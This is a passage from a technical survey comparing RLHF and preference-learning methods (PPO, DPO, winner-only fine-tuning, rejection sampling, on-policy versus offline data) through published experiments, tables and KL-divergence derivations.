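| PPO | Samples from the last few steps | Advantage times probability ratio, or 0 once clipping applies |
| GRPO, first step on a batch | A group of the policy's samples | Reward minus group average, divided by the group's standard deviation |

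Compared with winner-only fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, these updates offer four possible gains:

- A sign for bad responses. For fresh pairs from the policy this mostly reduces noise, but for pairs from elsewhere it can change the direction of training.
- A weight for each example. DPO's weight falls as the policy learns to separate a pair, and a policy gradient gives more weight to a response the further its reward lies from the baseline.
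- Scores for responses nobody judged. A reward model can raise D without any annotator having seen it, provided that its score for D is right.
- Samples that follow the policy. Fresh samples remove the pull towards an old policy or another model. But they rarely include a response like D, however good it is, until training has made it more common.

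## Early trials of fine-tuning on winners against PPO

The experiments that established RLHF date from 2020 to 2023 and, apart from OpenAI's largest models, used networks of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They are now mostly of historical interest, but they are still the usual evidence that PPO beats supervised fine-tuning. However, the two best-known ones compared PPO with imitation of human-written answers, not with fine-tuning on the winners of comparisons.

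### RLHF against human demonstrations

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a supervised baseline to imitate the posters' own summaries in a dataset of about 123,000 posts. Labellers then compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the team fitted a reward model to the comparisons and ran PPO against it. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

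The supervised models were limited by the quality of the posters' summaries they learned to imitate. Labellers gave the top score for overall quality to 23% of those summaries, 20% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, and 45% of those from a PPO model of the same size. Training on better summaries might have produced a better supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required labellers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries, which they considered too expensive. They also did not fine-tune a model on the winning summaries.

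The InstructGPT study has the same gap. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time. But the SFT model had learned only from demonstrations, while InstructGPT started from such a model and then learned from the rankings. The 73% therefore measures what the rankings and PPO together add to demonstrations. To isolate PPO's effect, the team would have needed to compare InstructGPT with a model fine-tuned on the top-ranked responses.

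### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI trained models on highly rated responses, and many people mistook them for RLHF models. OpenAI described the method, called FeedME, in *Model index for researchers*, a page it published in late 2022. According to the summary in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, using PPO with a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

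Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-003 with its predecessor. Scale had supplied human feedback for the newer model, so it was not a neutral judge. The newer model was much better at writing rhymed poems and at classifying Yelp reviews without examples. With four examples in the prompt, the older model classified the reviews slightly more accurately, at 91.6% against 87.2%. The newer model's summaries were about 65% longer.

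These differences cannot be credited to PPO, for several reasons:

- FeedME is not winner-only fine-tuning. A rating of 7 out of 7 is an absolute judgement, but a preference label is only relative. FeedME also used demonstrations.
- The models were successive products. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002, so the newer model may have had all of the older one's training and more.
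- Some of the samples behind text-davinci-002 may have come from RLHF models. A comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Jan Leike of OpenAI as saying that they came from "a mix of previously trained models". Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models. If RLHF was involved, text-davinci-002 could have picked up some of its effects by imitation.

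### AlpacaFarm

When researchers learned that text-davinci-002 had worked well without reinforcement learning, some questioned whether PPO was necessary. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlpacaFarm*, using the same starting model and set of comparisons for each method. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with answers. They then sampled two answers from the fine-tuned model for each of another 10,000 instructions and collected a preference label for each pair.

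The researchers collected one set of labels from 16 crowdworkers, at a cost of $3,000, and another from 13 simulated annotators, which were GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 with various prompts. They flipped a quarter of the simulated labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They then measured how often judges preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. People judged the models trained on human labels, and the simulated annotators, without the random flips, judged those trained on simulated labels. The simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

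The table gives the win rates in per cent, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points.

| Method | What it uses | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reward model's scores for fresh samples | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | Winners and losers | 46.8 | Not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | Reward model's favourite of 1,024 samples | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | SFT on the reward model's favourites | 41.9 | 45.7 |
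| Starting SFT model | Demonstrations only | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | SFT on winners | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Binary reward conditioning | SFT on winners and losers, each tagged as such | 32.4 | Not tested |

Binary FeedME, which fine-tunes only on winners, gained nothing in simulation and lost about six points with human labels. PPO beat it by 10 points in simulation and by 17 with human labels. This is the clearest early result in favour of PPO over winner-only fine-tuning.

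Binary FeedME could improve only slightly on the starting model, because that model had written both answers in every pair. Training on the winners therefore meant imitating the better of two samples. If judges rank answers consistently, the better of two beats a third sample two times in three, since each of the three is equally likely to be the best. Flipping a quarter of the labels lowers this to 58%. These figures are for a perfect imitator compared with the starting model, so they cannot be compared directly with win rates against text-davinci-003. They explain why any gain would be small, but not why the human win rate fell, which may have been partly due to chance. The human judges also gave the starting model a higher win rate (44.3%) than a model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations (40.7%), though Dubois and colleagues did not think the real difference was that large.

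Expert iteration, a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also trains by imitation. It worked best when copying the top-scoring answer of 16. The reward model scores such an answer above a fresh sample 16 times in 17. With human labels, expert iteration finished 7.8 points above Binary FeedME and 9.4 below PPO. Much of PPO's lead over winner-only fine-tuning therefore disappears when the model has better answers to copy. The rest could come from lowering the probability of bad samples or from drawing new samples as the policy changes. Tajwar and colleagues later tested these two explanations separately.

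Dubois and colleagues concluded that a separate reward model may be important, because the methods that learned directly from pairs did poorly. DPO doesn't fit this conclusion, since it has no separate reward model and matched PPO in simulation. Including the losers in training isn't enough either. Binary reward conditioning trains on winners with one tag and losers with another, then asks for an answer with the winner's tag, and it came last among the trained methods.

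### Length, prompts and tuning

PPO's lead in AlpacaFarm may partly reflect the judges' preference for long answers. Crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. Both also favoured answers with lists. With human labels, average length rose from 278 characters for the starting model to 371 for Binary FeedME, 458 for expert iteration and 683 for PPO after 40 steps.

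Asked the test question "Who made Berlin?", the starting model answered in one sentence that the German people did. The PPO model wrote a short history that included "Mayor Otto von Bismarck", who was Germany's chancellor and never mayor of Berlin. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether training had improved accuracy or knowledge. Answer length cannot explain the whole ranking, because Binary FeedME wrote longer answers than the starting model and still lost more often.

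Stiennon and colleagues had tried to limit this problem by using only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Even so, they estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between their PPO and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. After they corrected for length, people still preferred the PPO model's summaries to the original ones about 65% of the time.

The simulated results also depend on who judges. Human judges gave the PPO model trained on simulated labels a win rate of 43%, slightly below the starting model's 44%, whereas PPO had gained ten points under the simulated judges. PPO trained on labels from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator reached 50% with human judges, so the random flips and the varied annotators probably caused part of the shortfall.

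PPO also used more prompts. Binary FeedME trained on 10,000 winning answers, while PPO drew its samples from a separate set of 20,000 instructions with no labels. Each PPO step used 512 samples and performance peaked after 40 to 80 steps, so the best models had trained on roughly 20,000 to 40,000 scored answers. Expert iteration used the same additional instructions. The comparison holds the number of human labels constant, which matters to a developer paying for them, but it doesn't show how much the PPO algorithm itself contributes.

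Tuning is harder to assess. The researchers tuned all their methods on simulated preferences, but PPO has more settings than fine-tuning, and an off-the-shelf version might have done much worse. To make it work well, they had to change how it normalised advantages, start the value model from the reward model, and use a KL penalty ten times larger for human labels than for simulated ones.

### Winner-only fine-tuning in the DPO experiments

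Rafailov and colleagues tested winner-only fine-tuning, which they called Preferred-FT, in three experiments. The first used a task with a known reward to avoid biased judges. GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the results were. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs among them. They then compared each method's average reward with its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned the highest reward at every divergence, beating Preferred-FT and PPO, even when PPO could use the classifier's true scores.

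For summarization, they used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. DPO, PPO and Preferred-FT all started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model. GPT-4 then compared their summaries with the posters' own:

- DPO won about 61% of the time.
- PPO won about 57%.
- Preferred-FT did not improve significantly on the SFT model it started from.

The source of the pairs is probably one reason for Preferred-FT's result. By Stiennon and colleagues' counts, more than 28,000 of the nearly 65,000 comparisons included a human-written summary. When that summary won, Preferred-FT trained on the kind of text the SFT model had already trained on. Many of the other summaries came from similar supervised models.

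PPO's advantage here is also less certain than GPT-4's judgements suggest. Rafailov and colleagues asked people to compare summaries from the SFT model with PPO's best ones. The human judges chose the SFT summary in 43% of 122 judgements, so PPO's lead was only about one and a half standard errors. GPT-4 chose the SFT summary 27% of the time when the prompt asked only which was better, and 32% when it also asked for concision. The researchers added that request because GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. They did not ask people to judge Preferred-FT's summaries, but since it performed much like the SFT model, GPT-4 may have exaggerated its deficit too.

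The sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, had a larger effect. All of these comparisons used PPO at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. People preferred PPO's temperature-1 summaries to its temperature-0 summaries only 17% of the time. PPO also used additional unlabeled Reddit prompts that DPO did not.

The third experiment, on dialogue, did not really test PPO. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a preference pair. An unknown language model had written the responses, so there was no matching SFT model to start from. Rafailov and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the winners and used the result as the starting point for DPO. Preferred-FT is thus a stage of the DPO recipe here, and comparing the two measures what DPO adds.

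GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the winning responses in the dataset. A model that imitated those winners perfectly would win half the time. DPO was the only method that beat them without drawing many samples for every answer. Using a reward model to pick the best of 128 samples from the Preferred-FT model gave results similar to DPO's or slightly worse. For PPO, the researchers used a publicly available model trained by others, but they could not find a prompt or temperature with which it beat the base version of Pythia, so they treated best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

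### Why Unlikelihood failed

The unweighted version of DPO described earlier, which filled its summaries with the word "when", was a baseline that Rafailov and colleagues called Unlikelihood. It minimises

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how strongly training pushes down the loser, and the values tried ranged from 0.05 to 1. Each step moves the policy along $g(y_w) - \alpha\, g(y_l)$, in the notation used earlier. With $\alpha = 1$, the first step has the same direction as DPO's first step.

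The two methods diverge later in training, because Unlikelihood lacks DPO's weight. The downward push on the loser's own logit is $\alpha(1 - \pi(y_l))$, which grows as the loser becomes less likely. In the example with four responses and $\alpha = 1$, the downward push on A starts at 0.5 and approaches 1. The upward push on the winner shrinks as the winner becomes more likely.

The loss has the same imbalance. Suppose the winner and the loser both start with a probability of $10^{-20}$, which is common for a response of some length. Raising the winner's probability to 1 would reduce the loss by 46, which is the most the winner can contribute. Lowering the loser's probability to $10^{-40}$ would also reduce the loss by 46, and so would each further reduction by a factor of $10^{20}$, without limit. A losing answer consists mostly of ordinary words, so a network that keeps lowering its probability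 can lose the ability to write normal text.

Rafailov and colleagues reported Unlikelihood only for the sentiment task because its responses on the other two tasks were generally meaningless. DPO's results show that the losing response can still be useful, but the update needs some way to stop.

### When the winners are better

In AlpacaFarm and the summarization experiment, winner-only fine-tuning had few answers to learn from that were better than the starting model's own, since most came from that model or similar ones. Pan and colleagues' 2025 experiments on UltraFeedback, described earlier, used the best of five responses from outside sources. DPO still did better, as it had in 2023, but winner-only fine-tuning achieved more than 90% of DPO's gain. These experiments compared winner-only fine-tuning with DPO, so they do not show whether PPO would have kept its lead.

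## Separating fresh samples from negative gradients

In AlpacaFarm, PPO's lead over imitation could have come from its negative gradient, its fresh samples, or both. DPO on a fixed dataset has only the negative gradient, and repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning have only the fresh samples. Tajwar and colleagues used contrasts like this one to measure the two effects separately, and they also measured the effect of how many gradient steps a method takes on each sample.

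They found that imitation works about as well as any other method when the reference model already writes the best responses often. If it rarely writes them, fresh samples and negative gradients both help, and a method with both usually does best.

### A training loop with adjustable parts

All the online methods used the same loop. The policy generates a batch of $B$ responses, a reward model scores them, and the policy is trained on them in minibatches. With minibatches of 64 and $B = 64$, the policy updates once and then generates new responses. With $B = 256$, it updates four times, and the fourth update uses responses from a policy that is three updates old. A larger batch therefore makes the data staler without reusing any response. Raising $T$, the number of passes over each batch, also makes the data staler, but it gives more updates from the same amount of generated text.

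The methods without a negative gradient were winner-only fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reward-weighted regression (RWR). RWR is SFT on scored samples that weights each sample by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is tiny for a bad response but never negative. The methods with a negative gradient were PPO, REINFORCE, DPO and IPO. IPO is a relative of DPO that trains the gap between winner and loser towards a fixed size.

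### Tasks with a known best response

The simplest task was a bandit problem, in which the policy makes one choice, receives a reward and starts again. The prompt was a single token, and the response was ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The response's reward was the average of its tokens' rewards, which were similar for neighbouring tokens. One version of the reward peaked at token 70 and the other at token 20. The reference policy favoured tokens around 15. By its formula, token 20 was about eight times as likely as token 70, so a response of ten 20s was about a billion times as likely as one of ten 70s. The policy was a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, and it trained on the true reward, so errors in a reward model could not affect the result.

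Three more tasks used language models, and the true reward depended only on the length of the response. The researchers fitted a reward model to preference pairs, as in RLHF, but could check the true reward by counting tokens.

- In Min Length, the shorter response wins. The ideal response is empty, which the reference model almost never produces.
- In Mode Length, the response closer to 203 tokens wins. This is the average length in the dataset, so the reference model is already near the target.
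- In Skew Length, the shorter response wins again, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the pairs to short random lengths. The pairs therefore contain many good responses that the reference model would rarely write.

### What fresh samples added

In the bandit problem, the researchers fixed the total number of samples and varied how often the policy drew new ones. Small, frequent batches worked better whether the reward peaked at token 20 or token 70, but stale batches did much more harm when it peaked at token 70.

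PPO followed the same pattern on the length tasks. In Min Length, smaller batches produced shorter responses after the same number of updates. In Skew Length, the differences in the reward model's score were larger still. In Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference. The researchers then used Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with AlpacaFarm's instructions. The model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a "gold" reward model chose between them in place of people. REINFORCE and RWR both earned higher gold reward with fresher samples.

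Using each sample more than once did less damage. PPO performed about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one, and its clipping limits the influence of old samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no such protection against being pulled towards an older policy. It performed better with two passes than with one, but many passes hurt its performance.

All these runs compared new samples with older samples from the same policy. None compared a model's own samples with responses from a stronger model, though developers often have to choose between the two.

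### What the loser added

To isolate the negative gradient, the researchers gave every method a fixed dataset. In the cleanest test, on the bandit problem, rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised the probability of the best of ten reference responses to each prompt. A second version also lowered the probability of the other nine. It did much better with both rewards and closed most of the gap to IPO. To keep it stable, the researchers stopped lowering a response's probability once it fell below a threshold, a limit that Unlikelihood lacked.

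The advantage was smaller when the reward peaked near the reference policy's usual tokens. In a simpler version with one-token responses, imitating the best sample even beat IPO for that reward. With only 100 possible responses, ten samples cover a good part of the options.

On the length tasks, DPO clearly beat winner-only fine-tuning in Min Length and Skew Length, and the two performed similarly in Mode Length.

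| Task | Best responses under the reference model | Effect of fresher samples on PPO | DPO against winner-only fine-tuning, both offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Rare | Better | DPO clearly better |
| Mode Length | Common | Little change | Similar |
| Skew Length | Rare, but common in the pairs | Better, by a wider margin | DPO clearly better |

DPO also gained much more gold reward than winner-only fine-tuning on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. For UltraFeedback, the starting model was Mistral-7B after SFT on conversations generated by GPT-3.5, and the preference pairs included responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Tajwar and colleagues expected ordinary preference data to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because annotators favour longer answers than the reference model usually produces. Some of DPO's gain may therefore come from length, if the gold reward model also scores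 longer answers higher.

### Why imitation also raises the loser

During these runs, the researchers tracked the probabilities of winning and losing responses in held-out pairs. On both AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, fine-tuning only on winners raised the probabilities of losers as well. The gap between the two log-probabilities stayed close to zero with this method, while DPO widened it.

The gradients show how this can happen. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the winner's gradient, the loser's log-probability changes by about

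$$\eta\; g(y_w) \cdot g(y_l)$$

In the example with four free logits, this product is -0.285 for C and A, so raising C lowers A. In a real network, two answers to the same prompt share vocabulary, format and subject, so their gradients tend to point the same way. Training the model to write more like the winner also teaches it many features that the loser shares.

The effect of DPO depended on the model and the pairs. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO made winners more probable and losers less probable. With Pythia on AlpacaFarm, where the two responses came from the same model and were harder to tell apart, it made both less probable, and the lost probability went to responses outside the pairs. DPO still earned more gold reward on AlpacaFarm than winner-only fine-tuning, so widening the gap between winner and loser helped more than making the winner more probable.

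### Using both together

On-policy DPO, another name for online DPO, uses both fresh samples and negative gradients. In these experiments a reward model labelled the new pairs. The table compares on-policy DPO with methods that lack one of the two properties, and with PPO, which has both. The bandit column shows the reward for the version that peaks at token 70, with IPO in place of DPO. The other columns show the average length in tokens, where lower is better. The figures after ± are the paper's measure of spread.

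| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | No | Yes | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
| RWR on fresh samples | Yes | No | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 65.5 ± 36.7 | 15.8 ± 9.3 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

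On-policy DPO finished first or joint first on all three tasks, but neither fresh samples nor a negative gradient was consistently more useful than the other. Fresh samples without a negative gradient did better than a negative gradient without fresh samples in the bandit problem, but much worse in Min Length. In Min Length, offline DPO reached the same final length as on-policy DPO but took 1.3 hours on one GPU instead of 0.4. In Skew Length, offline DPO stopped improving after 0.12 hours, and its result is too variable to distinguish from PPO's or RWR's.

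PPO has the same two properties as on-policy DPO but did worse on both length tasks and took 5 to 7 hours. The two properties therefore don't fully determine how well a method works. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss extracts a stronger and less noisy signal from each batch. Their settings fit this explanation, since PPO drew only one response per prompt and so could not compare two answers to the same prompt, as on-policy DPO did. They also list four values of $\beta$ for DPO but only one starting value for PPO's KL penalty, so better tuning of PPO might have narrowed the gap.

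### Forward and reverse KL

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects through a single distinction. There are two ways to use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a policy $\pi$ is from a target distribution $q$:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{q(y)}$$

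The forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it is large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are common under the target. The reverse KL averages over the policy's responses instead, and is large when the policy often produces responses that are very unlikely under the target.

Suppose the target gives 49% to each of two good answers and 2% to a bad one, but the model is too limited to match the target. It can only spread its probability evenly or concentrate it on one good answer.

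| Policy | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Minimising the forward KL selects the spread policy, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. This is called mode-covering (a mode is a peak of the target distribution). Minimising the reverse KL selects the concentrated policy, which almost always gives the same good answer. This is called mode-seeking.

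*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives a general bound on the cost of neglect. If a set of responses has probability $a$ under the target and $b$ under the policy, the forward KL is at least

$$a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1-a) \log \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For the second good answer under the concentrated policy, this comes to 1.23, nearly all of the 1.24 in the table. The bound grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero, so imitation training heavily penalizes a policy for dropping anything common in its data.

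Reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL to the optimal policy $\pi^*$, because the RLHF objective equals $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a constant, as in the derivation of DPO. Offline weighted likelihood draws responses from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies each log-probability by a non-negative weight $F(x,y)$, which minimises a forward KL to the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,F(x,y)$.

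That second target depends on the weight. It is the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under RWR's weight of $e^{r/\beta}$, but under winner-only fine-tuning it is the distribution of winners, which may be barely better than the reference model. Winner-only fine-tuning therefore differs from PPO in both its target and its divergence, and some of its deficit would remain even with perfect training. The lemma about reverse KL also covers RWR and similar methods on fresh samples, but its proof assumes, rather than derives, that they share PPO's objective.

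### Which divergence moves faster

The choice between the spread and concentrated policies arose because the model could not match the target, but language models are flexible enough to come much closer. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that a flexible model can reach the same target with either divergence, and that the target may itself be concentrated. In the four-response example, the optimal policy produces D 29% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but more than 99.9% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. Even a perfect mode-covering method would therefore produce D almost every time when $\beta = 0.1$.

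Tajwar and colleagues accept that both divergences lead to the same place in the end. Their argument is about the route, because developers usually stop training early. With free logits, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $y$ by the following amounts, apart from a constant shared by all responses:

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,\big(q(y) - \pi(y)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\,\pi(y)\Big(\log \frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q)\Big)$$

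For the four-response policy with $\beta = 1$, the two steps are:

| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | D (reward 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Target probability | 0.146 | 0.238 | 0.323 | 0.293 |
| Forward KL step | -0.354 | -0.062 | +0.173 | +0.243 |
| Reverse KL step | -0.375 | +0.075 | +0.188 | +0.113 |

The reverse KL step is the exact policy gradient calculated earlier, which favours C over D because C is more common. The forward KL step favours D because D's probability is further from its target.

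The paper's theorem lists cases in which the reverse KL changes the relative probability of two responses more than the forward KL does. For example, if two responses have target probabilities of 40% and 20% and each is currently at 45%, a reverse KL step separates their log-probabilities by $0.31\eta$ and a forward KL step by $0.20\eta$. But if each is currently at 1%, the reverse KL step separates them by only $0.007\eta$, while the forward KL step still separates them by $0.20\eta$. The theorem excludes this second case by requiring the current probability to be large enough.

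The theorem therefore cannot explain why on-policy methods did best when good responses were rare, since the reverse KL is slow in that case. Two other features of the experiments explain it better. First, a forward KL step to $\pi^*$ needs samples from $\pi^*$, but an offline method has only samples from the reference model, which may include no response near the reward's peak. Second, the rewards rose gradually. A policy that writes tokens around 15 earns slightly more for tokens around 30, and once it writes those, its new samples include some around 45. Likewise, shortening a response of any length raises its reward. With fresh samples, a policy can therefore improve in small steps until it reaches responses that the reference model almost never produces. Fresh samples would help much less if the reward were zero everywhere except at the best response.

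### Conditions on the lemma about negative gradients

The theory classes offline DPO as mode-seeking too, by a different argument. Tajwar and colleagues consider any update along $c_1\,g(y_w) - c_2\,g(y_l)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are not negative. Setting $c_2$ to zero gives imitation. Compared with that, a negative gradient adds the following to the gap between the log-probabilities of winner and loser:

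$$\eta\,c_2\,\big(\lVert g(y_l)\rVert^2 - g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)\big)$$

The average of $g(y_l)$ over the policy's own responses is zero, so the second term also averages to zero, while the first is positive. For any winner, at least one loser must therefore make the whole expression positive. The first part of the lemma establishes only that a suitable dataset always exists, so a given dataset may still be unsuitable.

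The second part is the stronger claim that a negative gradient also leaves the winner more probable, and the loser less probable, than imitation would. It requires the average of $g(y_w) \cdot g(y_l)$ to be zero or less throughout training. This condition can fail even with free logits, as it does for C and D, where the product is +0.165. Lowering C's log-probability along its gradient makes D slightly less likely. It raises the logit of A, the worst response, the most because A is the most common. Tajwar and colleagues describe this tendency to favor the policy's most common responses as mode-seeking.

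Their experiments suggest that the condition often fails in real models. When fine-tuning only on winners also raises the probability of losers, the product is probably positive for typical pairs. On AlpacaFarm, DPO made winners less probable and imitation made them more probable, which is the opposite of what the second part would guarantee.

Other researchers dispute the classification itself. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extended DPO from two responses to $K$ responses drawn from the SFT model, with soft labels from a reward model. It proved that as $K$ grows, the gradient becomes that of the forward KL to the optimal policy. *Cal-DPO* (2024) likewise describes DPO's loss as minimising a forward KL "with negative gradients". If so, a method can lower the probability of rejected responses and still be mode-covering, so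 the two ideas the theory unites are separate.

Ji and colleagues also built a reverse KL counterpart to DPO, called EXO, and trained models with both losses on the same pairs. On Reddit summaries with Pythia-2.8B, EXO's output beat the SFT model's 83% of the time in GPT-4's evaluations, compared with 57% for DPO. Both losses have a negative gradient, and both were used without fresh samples. The result supports the view that the direction of the divergence matters, but it doesn't support grouping DPO with reinforcement learning.

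### Later tests with stronger models

Tajwar and colleagues' experiments used Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B, which are far weaker than current models. Reward models rather than people judged the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback results, and the paper leaves open how the quality of the reward model affects the findings.

Later work suggests that negative gradients are also useful in other settings. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen models on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. Training only to lower the probability of wrong answers often matched or beat PPO and GRPO. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports a critical phase of training in which an additional negative example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one. Both studies used answers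 that are definitely right or wrong, whereas the loser of a preference pair may be nearly as good as the winner.

The finding on fresh samples needs more qualification. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on other models' responses from UltraFeedback or on the model's own responses to the same prompts. The same preference model labelled both sets. The table gives the length-corrected win rate, in per cent, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

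| Starting model | Before training | After pairs from other models | After pairs from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from training on its own responses as from training on other models' responses. Zephyr, a Mistral-7B model like the one in Tajwar and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the others, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. But after a first round on other models' responses, Zephyr reached 33.3 when the second round used its own responses and 23.8 when it used more from the other models. Sun and colleagues infer that a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits from its own.

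This seems to contradict the rule, since Zephyr began much further from good answers than Llama-3 did. The difference is in what the fresh samples replaced. In Tajwar and colleagues' online runs, they replaced older samples from the same policy, which were no better. Zephyr's fresh samples replaced answers from a pool of models, some much stronger than Zephyr, and a weak model cannot sample good answers that it has not yet learned to produce.

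Which source of responses works better also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the DPO loss fixed and changed only the source of the pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's own responses gave higher win rates in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), while responses from other models gave higher win rates in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Overall, the two sources were nearly equal, at 27.3 and 27.9, and an even mixture reached 29.4. Mixing helped more for a Llama model trained only with SFT, which scored 15.2 with its own responses, 14.2 with the others and 20.6 with both.

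Li and Khashabi sampled the model's own responses once, before training, so their results concern the source of the responses in the pairs, not how often the policy generates new ones. Frequent resampling has risks. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make DPO unstable and greatly reduce its performance.

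## Pairs whose winner is no better than the model

A model that already writes good answers may have only worse ones to train on, and imitating them should make it worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the model can still improve if a poor answer is paired with an even poorer one. They argue that the difference in quality, or delta, gives training a useful direction even when neither answer is worth copying.

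### Imitation hurts and DPO helps

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The highest-rated model left, Vicuna-33B, had a rating of 1091, compared with 1103 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1176 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both Llama models on the remaining pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

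| Starting model | Before training | Winner-only fine-tuning | DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Winner-only fine-tuning did the most damage to the 8B model's ability to follow precise instructions, lowering its score on the IFEval test from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO instead raised that score to 81.1, but its average gain was only 0.6 points and its coding score fell slightly. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DPO avoids the harm of imitation than that a model can learn much from weak pairs. DPO avoids that harm because its first step cancels the pull towards imitating the source of the responses.

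### Three headings preferred to two

For a cleaner test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average when asked to include some. They collected responses with exactly two, three or nine headings and trained the model on about 16,000 examples at a time.

| Training | Winner | Loser | Headings after training |
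|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

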